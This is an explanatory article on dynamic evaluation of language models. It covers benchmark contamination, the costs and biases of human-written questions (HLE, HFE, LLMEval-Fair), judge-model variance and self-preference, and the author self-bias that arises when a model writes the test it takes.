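# Bias and cost of judge models and human question writers in dynamic evaluation of language models

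## Dynamic evaluation and the jobs of writing, answering and grading

Dynamic evaluation tests large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on questions that change from one round to the next. A round is one new set of questions together with the scores of all the models that took it. Evaluators replace the questions, alter them or generate new ones for each round to stop a model from scoring well merely because the answers were in its training data. The drawback is that for every round someone has to write the questions, decide which answers count as correct and grade the responses. Evaluators usually give these jobs to people, who are slow and expensive, or to a strong language model, which is fast and cheap but makes errors of its own.

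### Static benchmarks and contamination

Static benchmarks, the older kind of test, are fixed sets of questions and answers that evaluators reuse across models. A well-known example is HumanEval, which OpenAI introduced in 2021 to test code generation. Using the same questions for every model makes comparison easy. The questions are also usually on the public internet, where developers collect training data.

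Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. The survey *Benchmarking Large Language Models Under Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separates exact contamination, where a test item appears word for word, from syntactic contamination, where it appears with different punctuation, synonyms or phrasing. Researchers still disagree about whether a paraphrase should count, because it is hard to tell whether a model that answers the question correctly is recalling the paraphrase or reasoning. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several sources of contamination: benchmark files that web crawlers pick up, blog posts and solution write-ups, fine-tuning data that resembles the benchmark, and deliberate training on the test.

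SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public code repositories that the industry widely used to report progress from August 2024. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each problem over 15 turns. For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement. In one instance, Gemini did so when given little more than the task's ID. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

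To protect a static benchmark, its makers can plant marker strings so that developers can filter the files out, encrypt the questions, keep the answers private, or search for overlaps afterwards. Chen and colleagues find a weakness in each method. Marker strings don't stop a developer who wants the higher score, and encryption fails once a key leaks. Private answers prevent outsiders from checking the results, and overlap searches need training data that companies often don't release. These weaknesses have led benchmark makers to use fresh questions.

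### Where fresh questions come from

Chen and colleagues write a static benchmark as D = (X, Y, S), where X is the set of questions, Y the expected answers and S the function that scores a response against them. A dynamic benchmark adds a transformation T, which turns the seed set D into a new set for each round t:

Dₜ = Tₜ(D), for t = 1, …, N

Suppose the seed set holds a single question: if a two-pound cake takes 1.5 cups of flour, how many cups do two five-pound cakes take? Ten pounds of cake is five times the recipe, so the answer is 7.5. T₁ might change the 1.5 to 2, which makes the answer 10, and T₂ might change it to 3, which makes the answer 15. A model now has to work out the proportion to pass, because a memorized "7.5" is wrong. The transformation has to change the answer along with the question. If the new answer is wrong, the test penalizes models that answer correctly. The seed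 set can also be empty, in which case T creates the questions from nothing.

The survey sorts dynamic benchmarks into four types. The first uses material that people published after a model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. LiveCodeBench gathers new problems from coding competitions, and LiveBench draws on recent mathematics contests among other sources. Collecting such material takes continuous human effort, and competitions sometimes reuse old problems, so a recent question may still have appeared in the training data. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) gives the same warning about its own field, although its benchmark needs no separate answer key or judge because it measures how well a model predicts newly published text.

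The second type generates questions from rules. GSM-Symbolic fills templates of mathematics problems with random values. DyVal builds a random graph of linked calculations, describes it in words and asks for the value at the root. These questions rarely repeat, but their variety is limited, and a developer can train on the output of a published rule. In the third type, a language model produces the questions by rewriting old ones or interviewing the model under test, or several models divide up planning, writing and checking. The quality of these questions is often uncertain. The fourth type combines sources. LatestEval, for example, has a language model write reading-comprehension questions about recent news and other new text. Human annotators found that about 10% of its samples were unfaithful to the text or impossible to answer.

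To compare such benchmarks, Chen and colleagues propose six criteria. Correctness asks whether the answers are right, and scalability how many questions a given outlay produces. Collision is the overlap between one version of the test and another. Stability of complexity asks whether difficulty stays the same between versions, diversity how much the questions vary, and interpretability whether a person can follow how the questions came about. The scalability measure is an average over transformations:

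Scalability = average of |Tᵢ(D)| / (|D| × Cost(Tᵢ))

Here |D| is the number of seed questions and |Tᵢ(D)| is the number of new ones. If a language model turns 100 seed questions into 500 new ones for $50, the result is 500 / (100 × 50) = 0.1 new questions per seed question per dollar. If human writers charge $5,000 to do the same, the result is 0.001. Cost can also be measured in time or effort, so two results are comparable only if they use the same unit.

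The scalability measure does not count the cost of grading, which can easily exceed the cost of writing when many models take the test. It also does not count errors, so a set of 500 questions with 50 wrong answers gets the same figure as a set with none. If the evaluator pays someone to find the 50, the cost rises and scalability falls. This is the main reason correctness and scalability conflict, and Chen and colleagues list balancing them among the open problems of dynamic benchmarks. Their correctness measure compares each answer with that of an "oracle" that gives the true answer, and in practice the oracle is often a paid human expert.

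OpenAI found faulty answer keys in two coding benchmarks. In the SWE-bench Verified audit, engineers reviewed 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Many of the tests, which serve as the answer key, rejected working code. OpenAI then recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, which showed much less contamination. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the replacement's tasks were broken too, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation.

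### Who does which job

It helps to keep the jobs separate, as the survey's notation does: somebody writes the questions (X), somebody sets the reference answers (Y), and somebody or something grades the responses (S). Existing designs divide these jobs very differently. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users put their own question to two anonymous models and vote for the response they prefer.

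| Design | Writes the question | Fixes the answer key | Grades the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users | Nobody; there is no key | The same users, by vote |
| DyVal | A program | The program, by calculation | A comparison with the calculated value |
| LLM-as-an-Interviewer | GPT-4o, starting from existing datasets | The datasets for opening questions; GPT-4o for some follow-ups | GPT-4o |

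*LLM-as-an-Interviewer* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to interview other models. GPT-4o first rewrites a question from an existing dataset. In one example from the paper, a question about a cake, it changed "1.5 cups" to "y cups". It then grades the model's response. If the response is wrong, it gives a hint without revealing the solution and lets the model try again, and afterwards it asks a follow-up question.

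For the opening questions, the grading instructions include the dataset's own answer and reference solution, so people still supply much of the answer key. For the follow-ups, GPT-4o does all three jobs. When a model solves a problem from MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics, GPT-4o writes a new question about the solution, writes the answer to that question and grades the reply.

Rewriting the test questions removed most of the benefit of having trained on them. Kim and colleagues trained OLMoE, a small open model, on the MATH test questions, and it scored 0.84 on the originals but only 0.08 on the rewritten versions. However, a copy that they trained only on MATH's separate training questions also fell, from 0.10 to 0.05, even though it had not memorized any test answers. Some of the drop is therefore probably due to harder questions or stricter grading, since the interviewer marks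 the reasoning as well as the final answer. The survey's stability criterion concerns this problem.

Four of the paper's authors also checked samples of GPT-4o's work and accepted 89.5% of the rewritten questions, 85.8% of the feedback and 93.8% of the follow-up questions. GPT-4o sometimes mistakenly treated the reference solution as the only correct one. The method cost about $0.07 per evaluation at GPT-4-turbo prices, against an earlier estimate of $2.44 for a human evaluator, so there is a strong financial reason to tolerate some errors.

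A less obvious problem with combining the jobs is that it makes the cause of a skewed score hard to identify. When Llama-3.1-70B acted as interviewer, it gave itself higher follow-up scores than other interviewers gave it, but it also scored other models generously. Kim and colleagues could not determine whether it favored its own responses or had written easier questions. If a different model had written the questions, they could have kept the questions constant and changed only the judge. Some newer designs divide the jobs among several models. *LivingArena* (2026) describes AutoBench, which rotates models through the roles of question writer, contestant and judge. In LivingArena itself, a panel of models decides whether a question and its solution form a valid test before it grades any answer.

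### Why evaluators turned to judge models

A judge model is a language model that grades the responses of other models. The idea took hold in 2023, when developers were releasing many chat assistants and had no good way to compare them. Users strongly preferred assistants tuned with human feedback, but standard benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, did not effectively distinguish them from untuned models. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced two ways to measure this preference directly. MT-Bench is a set of 80 open-ended, two-turn questions, and Chatbot Arena collected around 30,000 user votes in a month.

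Human ratings were slow and costly, though, and most of the questions had no reference answer that a program could check. Measuring word overlap with a sample answer did not work for them either. Zheng and colleagues therefore tested GPT-4 as a substitute for human raters, as they and others had already done informally. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. This result concerns preferences between the chatbots of 2023, and is much weaker evidence that a judge can recognize a correct answer to a hard question.

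The same paper describes the forms judging can take. A judge can score one response alone, say from 1 to 10. This is simple, but it may miss small differences, and the scores are likely to change if the evaluator switches judges. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two responses to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models, so 10 models make 45 pairs and 50 make 1,225.

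In reference-guided grading, the judge also receives an answer key or worked solution. This can help even when the judge can solve the problem unaided, because a wrong response can mislead it. In a small test on ten mathematics questions, with each pair of responses shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials without a reference solution and in 3 of 20 with one.

### Bias and random error

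Evaluation bias is the difference between the score a test gives on average and the ability it is meant to measure:

Bias = E[estimate] − true ability

E[estimate] is the average score over many repetitions of the test, each with new questions. Random error is the scatter of individual results around that average. Adding more questions reduces the scatter but does not change the bias.

A model that can answer 80% of some kind of question will score 72% on average if the answer key is wrong for one question in ten and marks every response to those questions as incorrect. Increasing the test from 100 questions to 10,000 reduces the standard error from about 4.5 percentage points to less than half a point, but the bias remains −8 points.

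A judge model introduces a similar problem. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, consider a test with n questions, m responses to each question and K judges from a pool of P. They break down the variance of a model's score as follows:

question variance / n + response variance / (nm) + residual variance / (nmK) + (judge variance / K) × (P − K) / (P − 1)

The last term does not contain n. It counts as variance when judges are chosen at random, but once an evaluator has settled on one judge, that judge's leniency or strictness biases every score. On MT-Bench, with one response per question and one judge, this term made up more than 94% of the variance. Zhu and colleagues compare each judge with the average of five judges, not with the truth, so an error that all five share would not show up.

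How much a bias matters depends largely on how it affects the models' ranking. In the same experiment, Gemini 3 Flash scored each of five models 1.1 to 1.3 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did on a ten-point scale. Both judges still put the same model first and the same two models last. They disagreed on the order of the other two, which Claude scored only 0.03 points apart. Although a shift like this is harmless to someone who only wants to know which model is better, it is a serious problem when testing whether a model meets a fixed standard.

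As a judge, Qwen 2.5 7B scored all five models between 7.87 and 8.02 and put itself level with Gemini at the top, although the five judges together ranked it last. This fits self-preference, a judge model's tendency to choose its own response over another of equal quality. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) isolates the part of judges' disagreement that varies between tested models, the part that can reorder a ranking, and shows that adding questions cannot reduce it.

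Errors in an answer key often affect the ranking of models less than their scores. In simulations for *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark on the time and memory that code needs, wrong labels changed every model's score by nearly the same proportion, and few pairs of models changed places. The evidence on contamination is mixed. *MMBench-Live* (2026) cites experiments in which even a little contamination inflated scores, most of all for larger models, while Tan and colleagues cite work in which inflated scores need not change the order of a leaderboard. An answer key written by one of the tested models is more worrying than randomly wrong labels, because its mistakes are likely to match that model's own and so raise that model's score relative to the others. This advantage is known as author self-bias.

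## Having people write the questions

When people write both the questions and the answers, no tested model contributes to the answer key, so author self-bias disappears. People can also ask about things that nobody has published. However, the evaluator has to spend money and time again for every round, and who the writers are and how they pick their questions introduce some biases.

### From recruiting to revision

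Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a well-documented example of people writing benchmark questions on a large scale. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, released it in January 2025 because leading models already scored above 90% on MMLU. HLE is a static benchmark, but an evaluator who wants new expert questions for each round has to follow much the same steps.

In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium describe how the organizers recruited question writers. They offered $500,000 in prizes, and co-authorship to anyone whose question they accepted. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees. Each had to supply an original question that a web search would not answer,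 a short answer that is easy to check, and a full solution.

Writers tested their questions on models before any human review. They made more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed to answer correctly. Reviewers with graduate degrees then gave each of these questions one to three reviews and helped its writer improve it. That left about 6,000 candidates, from which the organizers and expert reviewers approved a public set of 2,500 questions and a private set. The total number of attempts works out to about 28 for each question in the public set. After release, the organizers paid people to report errors and removed questions whose answers a model with a search engine could easily look up.

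*Humanity's First Exam* (HFE), by contrast, collects questions that people find easy and models sometimes get wrong, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) finished 321 "seed" questions in May and June 2026. From June 26 to July 26, they managed to write four variants each for 315 of the seeds by renaming things, reordering clauses or changing the picture. This gave 1,575 questions, including the seeds.

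Four people then solved each seed without tools, and a reviewer graded their answers. The median time was 1.5 minutes, which puts the 1,260 responses at about 32 hours of solving. Kelly and colleagues dropped 64 families (each a seed with its variants) because fewer than three of the four people had solved the seed. An audit then removed 115 of the remaining 251 for ambiguous wording, wrong answers, grading problems or variants that changed the task. After they also cut one variant from each surviving family, 544 questions in 136 families were left, about a third of what they had written. Nearly half of the audited families failed even though the questions were simple, so an evaluator who skips the audit to save time takes a considerable risk.

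### What the documented costs paid for

HLE's prize pool comes to $200 for each of the 2,500 public questions. The organizers paid $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, so most question writers received only co-authorship. The $200 excludes reviewers, organizers, model calls and the time writers spent on questions that failed. An evaluator who could not offer co-authorship of a prominent paper would probably have to pay more.

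For *LLMEval-Fair*, a dynamic evaluation from Fudan University in Shanghai, experts screened existing exam questions from Chinese universities instead of writing new ones, so its cost, which looks about a thousand times lower, does not include writing questions. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) report paying 38 experts $48,700 to annotate and clean a bank of more than 220,000 questions, or about $0.22 each. The experts kept 78,009 exam questions, and a language model turned these into 228,604 by changing their format. The cost per question kept was $0.62.

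Two annotators reviewed each question. Each of the 38 annotators worked for 30 to 60 days and, if they divided the work evenly, made at least 4,100 reviews. That is roughly 70 to 140 reviews a day, or three to seven minutes per review in an eight-hour day. This is enough time to spot a garbled question or an obviously wrong answer, but hardly enough to write a good exam question.

KMMLU-Pro also started from existing exams. For *From KMMLU-REDUX to PRO*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025) assembled 2,822 questions from the licensing exams of 14 Korean professions, including physicians, patent attorneys and accountants. For most of the exams, they downloaded the official PDFs and had GPT-4o extract the text. Annotators corrected the result and, where possible, described images in words. This took 23 annotators 8 working days and cost about $14,000, or roughly $5 per question, not including the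 writing of the questions, which the Korean authorities had already paid for.

For MRMR, a benchmark on searching for documents with both text and images, each question took about 10 minutes to annotate and 4 to validate. At that rate, 1,000 questions would take one person 233 hours, or about six weeks of full-time work, but the project lasted three months. The per-question times don't include recruiting, training, waiting for reviewers or settling disagreements.

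| Benchmark | What people did | Documented cost or time | Per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | Wrote new expert questions with solutions | $500,000 in prizes | $200 of prize money |
| KMMLU-Pro | Corrected the extracted text of official exams | About $14,000; 23 annotators for 8 working days | About $5 |
| LLMEval-Fair | Screened and cleaned existing exam questions | $48,700 for 38 experts | $0.62 per screened question; about $0.22 per question in the bank |
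| MRMR | Annotated and validated questions | Three months | 14 minutes |

These unit costs cover different work. The cheapest projects reused questions that others had written and tested on students or candidates. This is a sensible way to save money, but it ties the evaluator to the exam boards' subjects and timetable. Hong and colleagues plan one new release a year because the licensing exams are annual. The exams are also public, so a model released a few months later may have been trained on them.

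### LLMEval-Fair and the use of a large bank

A large bank lets an evaluator pay for questions once and draw many different tests from them. For each run, LLMEval-Fair draws 1,000 questions, about 100 from each of ten disciplines. Within a discipline, the draw keeps the bank's proportions of question types and subfields. The system removes the answers, sends the questions in a fixed order, and marks each one as used so that it does not come up again. A bank of 228,604 questions is enough for 228 such tests. Zhang and colleagues evaluated nearly 60 models at least three times each, which would use up about 180 tests, so even this bank needs regular additions.

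The expanded bank has fewer separate questions than its size suggests. One original question asks for the largest possible number of nodes in a certain binary tree and offers 39, 52, 111 and 119 as answers. The expanded bank replaces it with four questions, each asking whether one of these numbers is correct. Three have the answer "false," so a model that always said "false" would get 75% of the verdicts right. The four also test the same fact, so a model that has seen one of them in training has an advantage on the other three.

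Zhang and colleagues tested five models on original and expanded questions. The models ranked in the same order on both sets, and their average scores did not differ significantly. But with only five models, the 95% confidence interval for that difference ran from −5.4 to +4.1 points, and o3-mini scored 5.9 points higher on the expanded questions. The test therefore cannot rule out an effect large enough to matter when comparing models with similar scores.

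The record runs from June 2023 to December 2025. Zhang and colleagues usually tested a model within a week of its release, and fixed the exact version. Scores rose and then leveled off at around 90 out of 100. ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro led with 93.67, DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.23, GPT-5 87.90 and GPT-4o 82.51. Zhang and colleagues attribute the plateau to limits of the models. Part of it may come from the test, because errors in the answer key would lower every model's score, and the grading rules penalize some correct answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored below the older V3 partly because it tended to give the right answer within a long explanation, where it was hard to find.

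The ranking of several models stayed the same across three draws of 1,000 questions and larger draws of 2,000 and 4,000. The evidence that the bank ranks models more accurately than static benchmarks do is much weaker. Zhang and colleagues compared the bank's ranking of six models with their rankings on C-Eval and AGIEval, two public exam benchmarks, and found correlations of about 0.66 to 0.71, none of which is statistically significant with so few models. They also removed words from the questions and asked models to fill the gaps, which should be easier if a model has memorized the text. DeepSeek-V3 completed 136 of 1,000 questions from C-Eval and 80 from the private bank, but o3-mini completed more from the private bank (75) than from C-Eval (45).

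GPT-4o graded the responses from 0 to 3 with the correct answer in front of it. To check it, Zhang and colleagues spent $10,000 on grading by 18 experts, who judged the responses of 13 models. The abstract reports 90% agreement, but the statistic is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

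GPT-4o's agreement with the experts averaged a kappa of 0.90 in the first round and 0.89 in the second. If chance agreement were 50%, a kappa of 0.90 would mean that they agreed on 95% of responses, so "90% agreement" understates the result. Doubao and Gemini averaged between 0.40 and 0.49 on the same task, so the choice of judge mattered a great deal. Good agreement doesn't show that the answer key is correct, because a judge that follows a wrong key repeats its errors.

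The biggest problem with using the bank today is that it is no longer private. Zhang and colleagues have published all 220,000 questions so that others can reproduce their work. New models can train on them, which makes the bank in effect a very large static benchmark.

### The cost of small sets in precision

An evaluator who cannot afford thousands of new questions has to accept more random error. For a test with right-or-wrong answers, the standard error of a score is

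SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the model's true proportion of correct answers and n is the number of questions. The error is largest at p = 0.5. With 200 questions it is √(0.25/200) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. With 2,500 questions, the size of HLE, it is exactly 1 point. A 95% confidence interval is about twice as wide in each direction, so a model that scores 50% on the small set could easily have a true score of 43% or 57%.

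At $200 per question, the small set costs $40,000 and the large one $500,000, so the evaluator pays 12.5 times as much to reduce the error by a factor of 3.5. Halving the error takes four times as many questions, so human authoring quickly gets expensive when the tested models have similar scores. Giving every model the same questions helps because differences in difficulty then largely cancel out. Comparisons of scores between two rounds do not have this advantage.

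Variants of one question add less information than new questions do. In HFE, the main score is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right on all four tries, averaged over the 136 families. Gemini 4 Neon scored 85.8% and Gemini 4 Carbon 80.5%, each with a margin of error of about 6 points. The set separated strong models from weak ones, with scores from 18.6% to 92.4%, but it gives little reason to prefer Neon to Carbon. The comparison would have been more precise if the questions in the families that failed the audit had been sound.

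### Authoring time and the useful life of a test

ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like reasoning tasks, shows how quickly a hard test can lose its value. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and leading models scored under 1%, according to "ARC-AGI-3" (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026). By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one. ARC Prize verified the 100% result, which Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) reports in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb."

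If a team needs six months to write a test that stays useful for eight months, it has to start on the next one two months after release. Paying for more question writers helps only with work that people can do in parallel. That usually includes writing questions, but often not designing the format or settling disputed answers.

HFE became easy for the best models even sooner. Of the 18 models in its main comparison, 16 came out after Kelly and colleagues finished collecting questions. When they published in November 2026, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The stricter family score still left room for improvement, so the set remained useful for measuring consistency.

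Some tests last longer, such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from the end of 2023. In a podcast from Epoch AI, a research group that builds and runs benchmarks, benchmarking lead Greg Burnham estimates that models took two years to exhaust it. He credits the effort behind it, which included having experts in one science try the questions of another. But effort doesn't guarantee that a test will last. His colleague Tom Adamczewski worked on MirrorCode, in which a model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, and models had mastered many of the early tasks before the benchmark was released.

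The HLE organizers plan HLE-Rolling, a version with regular corrections and new questions. They may not need another $500,000 each time. In the first version of *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) invited further questions in return for co-authorship but no prize money, and thousands arrived. People still had to review each one by hand, and experts may not keep volunteering once the novelty has worn off.

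### Who volunteers and what they know

An open call attracts people who like writing hard questions with short answers. In HLE, 41% of the questions are mathematics, while the humanities and social sciences together make up 9% and engineering 4%. A 10-point improvement in mathematics alone raises a model's overall score by 4.1 points, while the same improvement in engineering raises it by 0.4. HLE also required clear English and ruled out open-ended questions. The total score depends heavily on which experts took part, though this doesn't make the questions bad.

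The evaluator can correct an imbalance between subjects fairly easily. Medicine makes up almost half of LLMEval-Fair's question bank, but a quota of about 100 questions per discipline keeps it from dominating the score. A quota cannot, however, supply subjects or kinds of question that nobody contributed. LLMEval-Fair left out agronomy, the arts and philosophy because it had too few questions in those subjects when sampling began.

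HFE has a different bias, toward absurd errors. Kelly and colleagues based their categories partly on widely shared social media posts about such errors, and required each question to have "shock value" when a leading model failed it. Their results help identify weaknesses, but they do not show how often models fail at ordinary simple tasks.

### Wrong answers that survive review

Human experts also make mistakes in answer keys, and discarding the questions that models answer correctly can increase the share of questions with wrong keys. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys. A strong model solves 80% of the 950 sound questions, and the organizers discard those 760. The model almost never gives the wrong answer listed in the key, so nearly all 50 faulty questions stay. The share of questions with wrong keys rises from 5% to about 21% (50 of 240).

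This makes expert review especially important after such a filter, but Phan and colleagues acknowledge that HLE's reviewers did not have to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes. The organizers later had students from leading US universities fully solve samples of the questions. After two audits and further corrections, they estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers in the public set.

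The figure depends on the subject and on how disagreement is counted. In a review of biology, chemistry and health questions, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI found about 18% disagreement, which would have been 25% if one dissenting reviewer were enough to mark a question as disputed. FutureHouse, a research organization, had earlier estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. The HLE organizers reply that some answers rest on an old paper or on hands-on laboratory experience that one reviewer can easily miss. This is a fair point, but it also shows how hard it is to verify an answer key at the edge of expert knowledge. If all the disputed 15.4% were wrong, a model with perfect knowledge would score about 85%.

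### Keeping the questions that particular models fail

The same filter also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose models A and B each reliably answer 500 of 1,000 draft questions, including 300 that both can answer. The evaluator tests only A and keeps the 500 questions that it fails. B can answer 200 of those, so B now scores 40% and A scores 0%, although both scored 50% on the full set.

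Real models are less consistent, and a model that failed once may succeed on the next try. Let a and b be the two models' chances of answering a given question correctly, and let both average μ over all the drafts. If the evaluator keeps only the questions that A failed on one attempt, B's expected lead over A is

(Var(a) − Cov(a, b)) / (1 − μ)

Var(a) measures how much A's chance of success varies from question to question, and Cov(a, b) measures how much the two models' chances rise and fall together across questions. In the example, the lead is (0.25 − 0.05) / 0.5 = 0.4. The penalty is zero if both models have the same strengths and weaknesses, or if A's failures are purely random. It is large when each model tends to succeed on questions that the other fails.

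HLE filtered its questions with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus two more OpenAI models for questions without images. It kept an exact-answer question only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model got it right. GPT-4o and o1 therefore scored low on the published set, at 2.7% and 8.0%. GPT-5, which came later, scored 25.3%, partly because of real progress and partly because nobody had removed the questions it could answer. Its developers also had access to the public questions, which is why the organizers list later models separately.

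The size of the penalty in HLE is hard to determine. In the first version, Grok 2 scored 3.8% and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 6.2%. Neither model was used to filter the questions, and both scored within the range of the models that were. This suggests that most models of that generation failed on the same questions, which would keep the penalty small. A cleaner test would compare all of these models on the draft questions before filtering.

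HFE's filter was milder. Five models each answered every seed question four times, and a question was kept if at least one of the 20 responses was wrong. Seven models answered the variants under a similar rule. None of the seven appears in the main ranking, so the direct penalty does not arise there. An indirect penalty is possible if new models inherit weaknesses from their predecessors. Three of the seven came from Google, three from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI, so the selection would then favor OpenAI, whose models took three of the top four places. Those models may also simply be better, and the published results are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

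The human scores in HFE have the opposite bias. People answered 80.3% of the original seeds correctly, but 90.8% of those that remained after filtering. Part of the increase is automatic, because Kelly and colleagues had dropped the seeds that two or more of the four people got wrong. To compare people and models fairly, an evaluator should test both on questions that neither group helped to select. The simplest precaution for a fair ranking of models is to leave out the filter models.

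### The case for human authors

The biases of human authors are at least not tied to one of the models being compared, provided the filter is fair. Experts can also draw on unpublished research and practical experience, whereas a system such as EternalMath builds its questions from published mathematics papers. Official exams also have a recognized standard. KMMLU-Pro applies the pass marks of the licensing exams where it can, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 12 of the 14 exams while o1, with a slightly higher average score, passed 10. An average score hides uneven knowledge across subjects, which matters for a license.

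Burnham and Adamczewski argue that harder benchmarks are still worth paying for, even when one costs millions of dollars. In their view, knowing what AI can do becomes more valuable as AI becomes more capable, so the benefits may keep up with the costs. Burnham suggests judging the expense as a share of AI companies' revenue. He adds that even a test that models solve on the day of its release is informative, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a measurement. Epoch AI builds benchmarks, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument is reasonable for a test that informs important decisions. It is less convincing for routine rounds, where an evaluator has to pay repeatedly to measure small differences between similar models.

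The kind of question also matters. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes text-only tasks that are easy to grade and take human experts a few hours as an obsolete basis for benchmarks. It recommends tasks with images, much longer tasks, work that is hard to grade, and problems that no person has solved. Most of these take more time and money to create, but some don't. For example, Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models in which step of the manual each part first appears. The best models scored around 40%.

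Burnham also recommends publishing a small sample of questions first, toward the hard end of the planned difficulty range. If models solve it right away, the team has lost weeks instead of months. Adamczewski guesses, with little confidence, that language models double his speed in building benchmarks. Burnham has found them less helpful for Epoch AI's collection of unsolved mathematics problems, where the hard part is thinking of a problem that is interesting, unsolved and still possible to check.

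## Having a model write the questions

Language models write questions much faster and more cheaply than experts, so an evaluator can afford a new set for every round. The main drawback is author self-bias, a model's advantage on a test that it wrote. This bias is hard to avoid because evaluators usually want a strong model to write the questions, and strong models are also the ones they most want to test.

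### Familiar subjects, familiar wording and repeated mistakes

A model that picks its own topics may pick ones on which it performs well, and it may phrase the questions in a way that is easy for it to interpret. Mistakes in the answer key are probably a bigger problem, because the model that wrote the key is likely to repeat them when it takes the test.

Suppose the answer key is wrong on 10 of 100 questions. When the model that wrote the questions takes the test, it repeats 8 of those errors and answers the other 92 questions correctly. It scores 98, because the 8 repeated errors match the key and only 2 of its correct answers don't. A rival that answers all 100 questions correctly scores 90. The test therefore puts the author model 8 points ahead of a rival that is actually 8 points better.

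In this example, the author's false lead always equals the number of the key's errors it repeats, so one repeated error would put it ahead of a rival that answered every question correctly. If neither model had given any of the key's wrong answers, both would have scored 90.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, prove that models agree with their own keys more than with one another's, on average. Let pᵢ(y) be the chance that model i gives the answer y to a question. If the model writes the key and later answers the question independently, the chance of a match is the sum of pᵢ(y)² over all possible answers. E₁ is the average of this chance over T models. E₂ is the average chance of a match when the key's author and the test taker are each drawn at random from the same T models. Then

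E₁ − E₂ = (1 / 2T²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ Σ_y (pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y))²

which cannot be negative. Take two models and a question with two possible answers, A and B. One model answers A 80% of the time, and the other answers B 80% of the time. Each matches its own key with a chance of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, but matches the other's key with a chance of only 0.32. E₁ is therefore 0.68, E₂ is 0.50, and the difference is 0.18.

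The proof holds whether A or B is correct. The result also holds only on average across models. For example, a model that varies between two answers can match a more consistent model's answer key more often than its own.

### The size of the advantage in mathematics and language understanding

A high score on a self-written test may only mean that the test is easy. Yuan and colleagues therefore divide a model's score by the average score of a group of reference models on the same test, and compare the result with the same ratio on a human-written benchmark:

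R = model's score / average score of the reference models

Self-bias = R on the model's own test − R on the human-written benchmark

For example, a model might score 50% on a human-written benchmark where the reference models also average 50%, and 66% on its own test where they average 60%. R rises from 1.0 to 1.1, so the self-bias is 0.1. Of the model's 16-point gain, 10 points come from the test being easier and 6 from the model's advantage as its author.

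Yuan and colleagues had seven models write tests with BenchMaker, an existing method for generating benchmarks. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen-Plus, QwQ-32B and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from a DeepSeek model. For comparison, they used MATH and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models average 60%, these are gains of about 6 and 3.5 points, enough to change the order of models with similar scores.

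The human-written benchmarks are an imperfect standard because some of the models had probably trained on them. A contamination test flagged two of the seven models for MATH and four for MMLU-Pro. Contamination raises a model's R on the human benchmark, which makes its self-bias look smaller and makes the uncontaminated models look more biased than they are. A simple check could subtract a model's bias on the other six models' tests from its bias on its own test, which removes the human-written benchmark from the calculation.

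To separate the causes, Yuan and colleagues let the author model supply only one part of the test at a time.

| What the author model supplied | Self-bias in mathematics | Self-bias in language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| The whole test | 0.103 | 0.058 |
| Only the answer key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Only the subject matter | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Only the wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |

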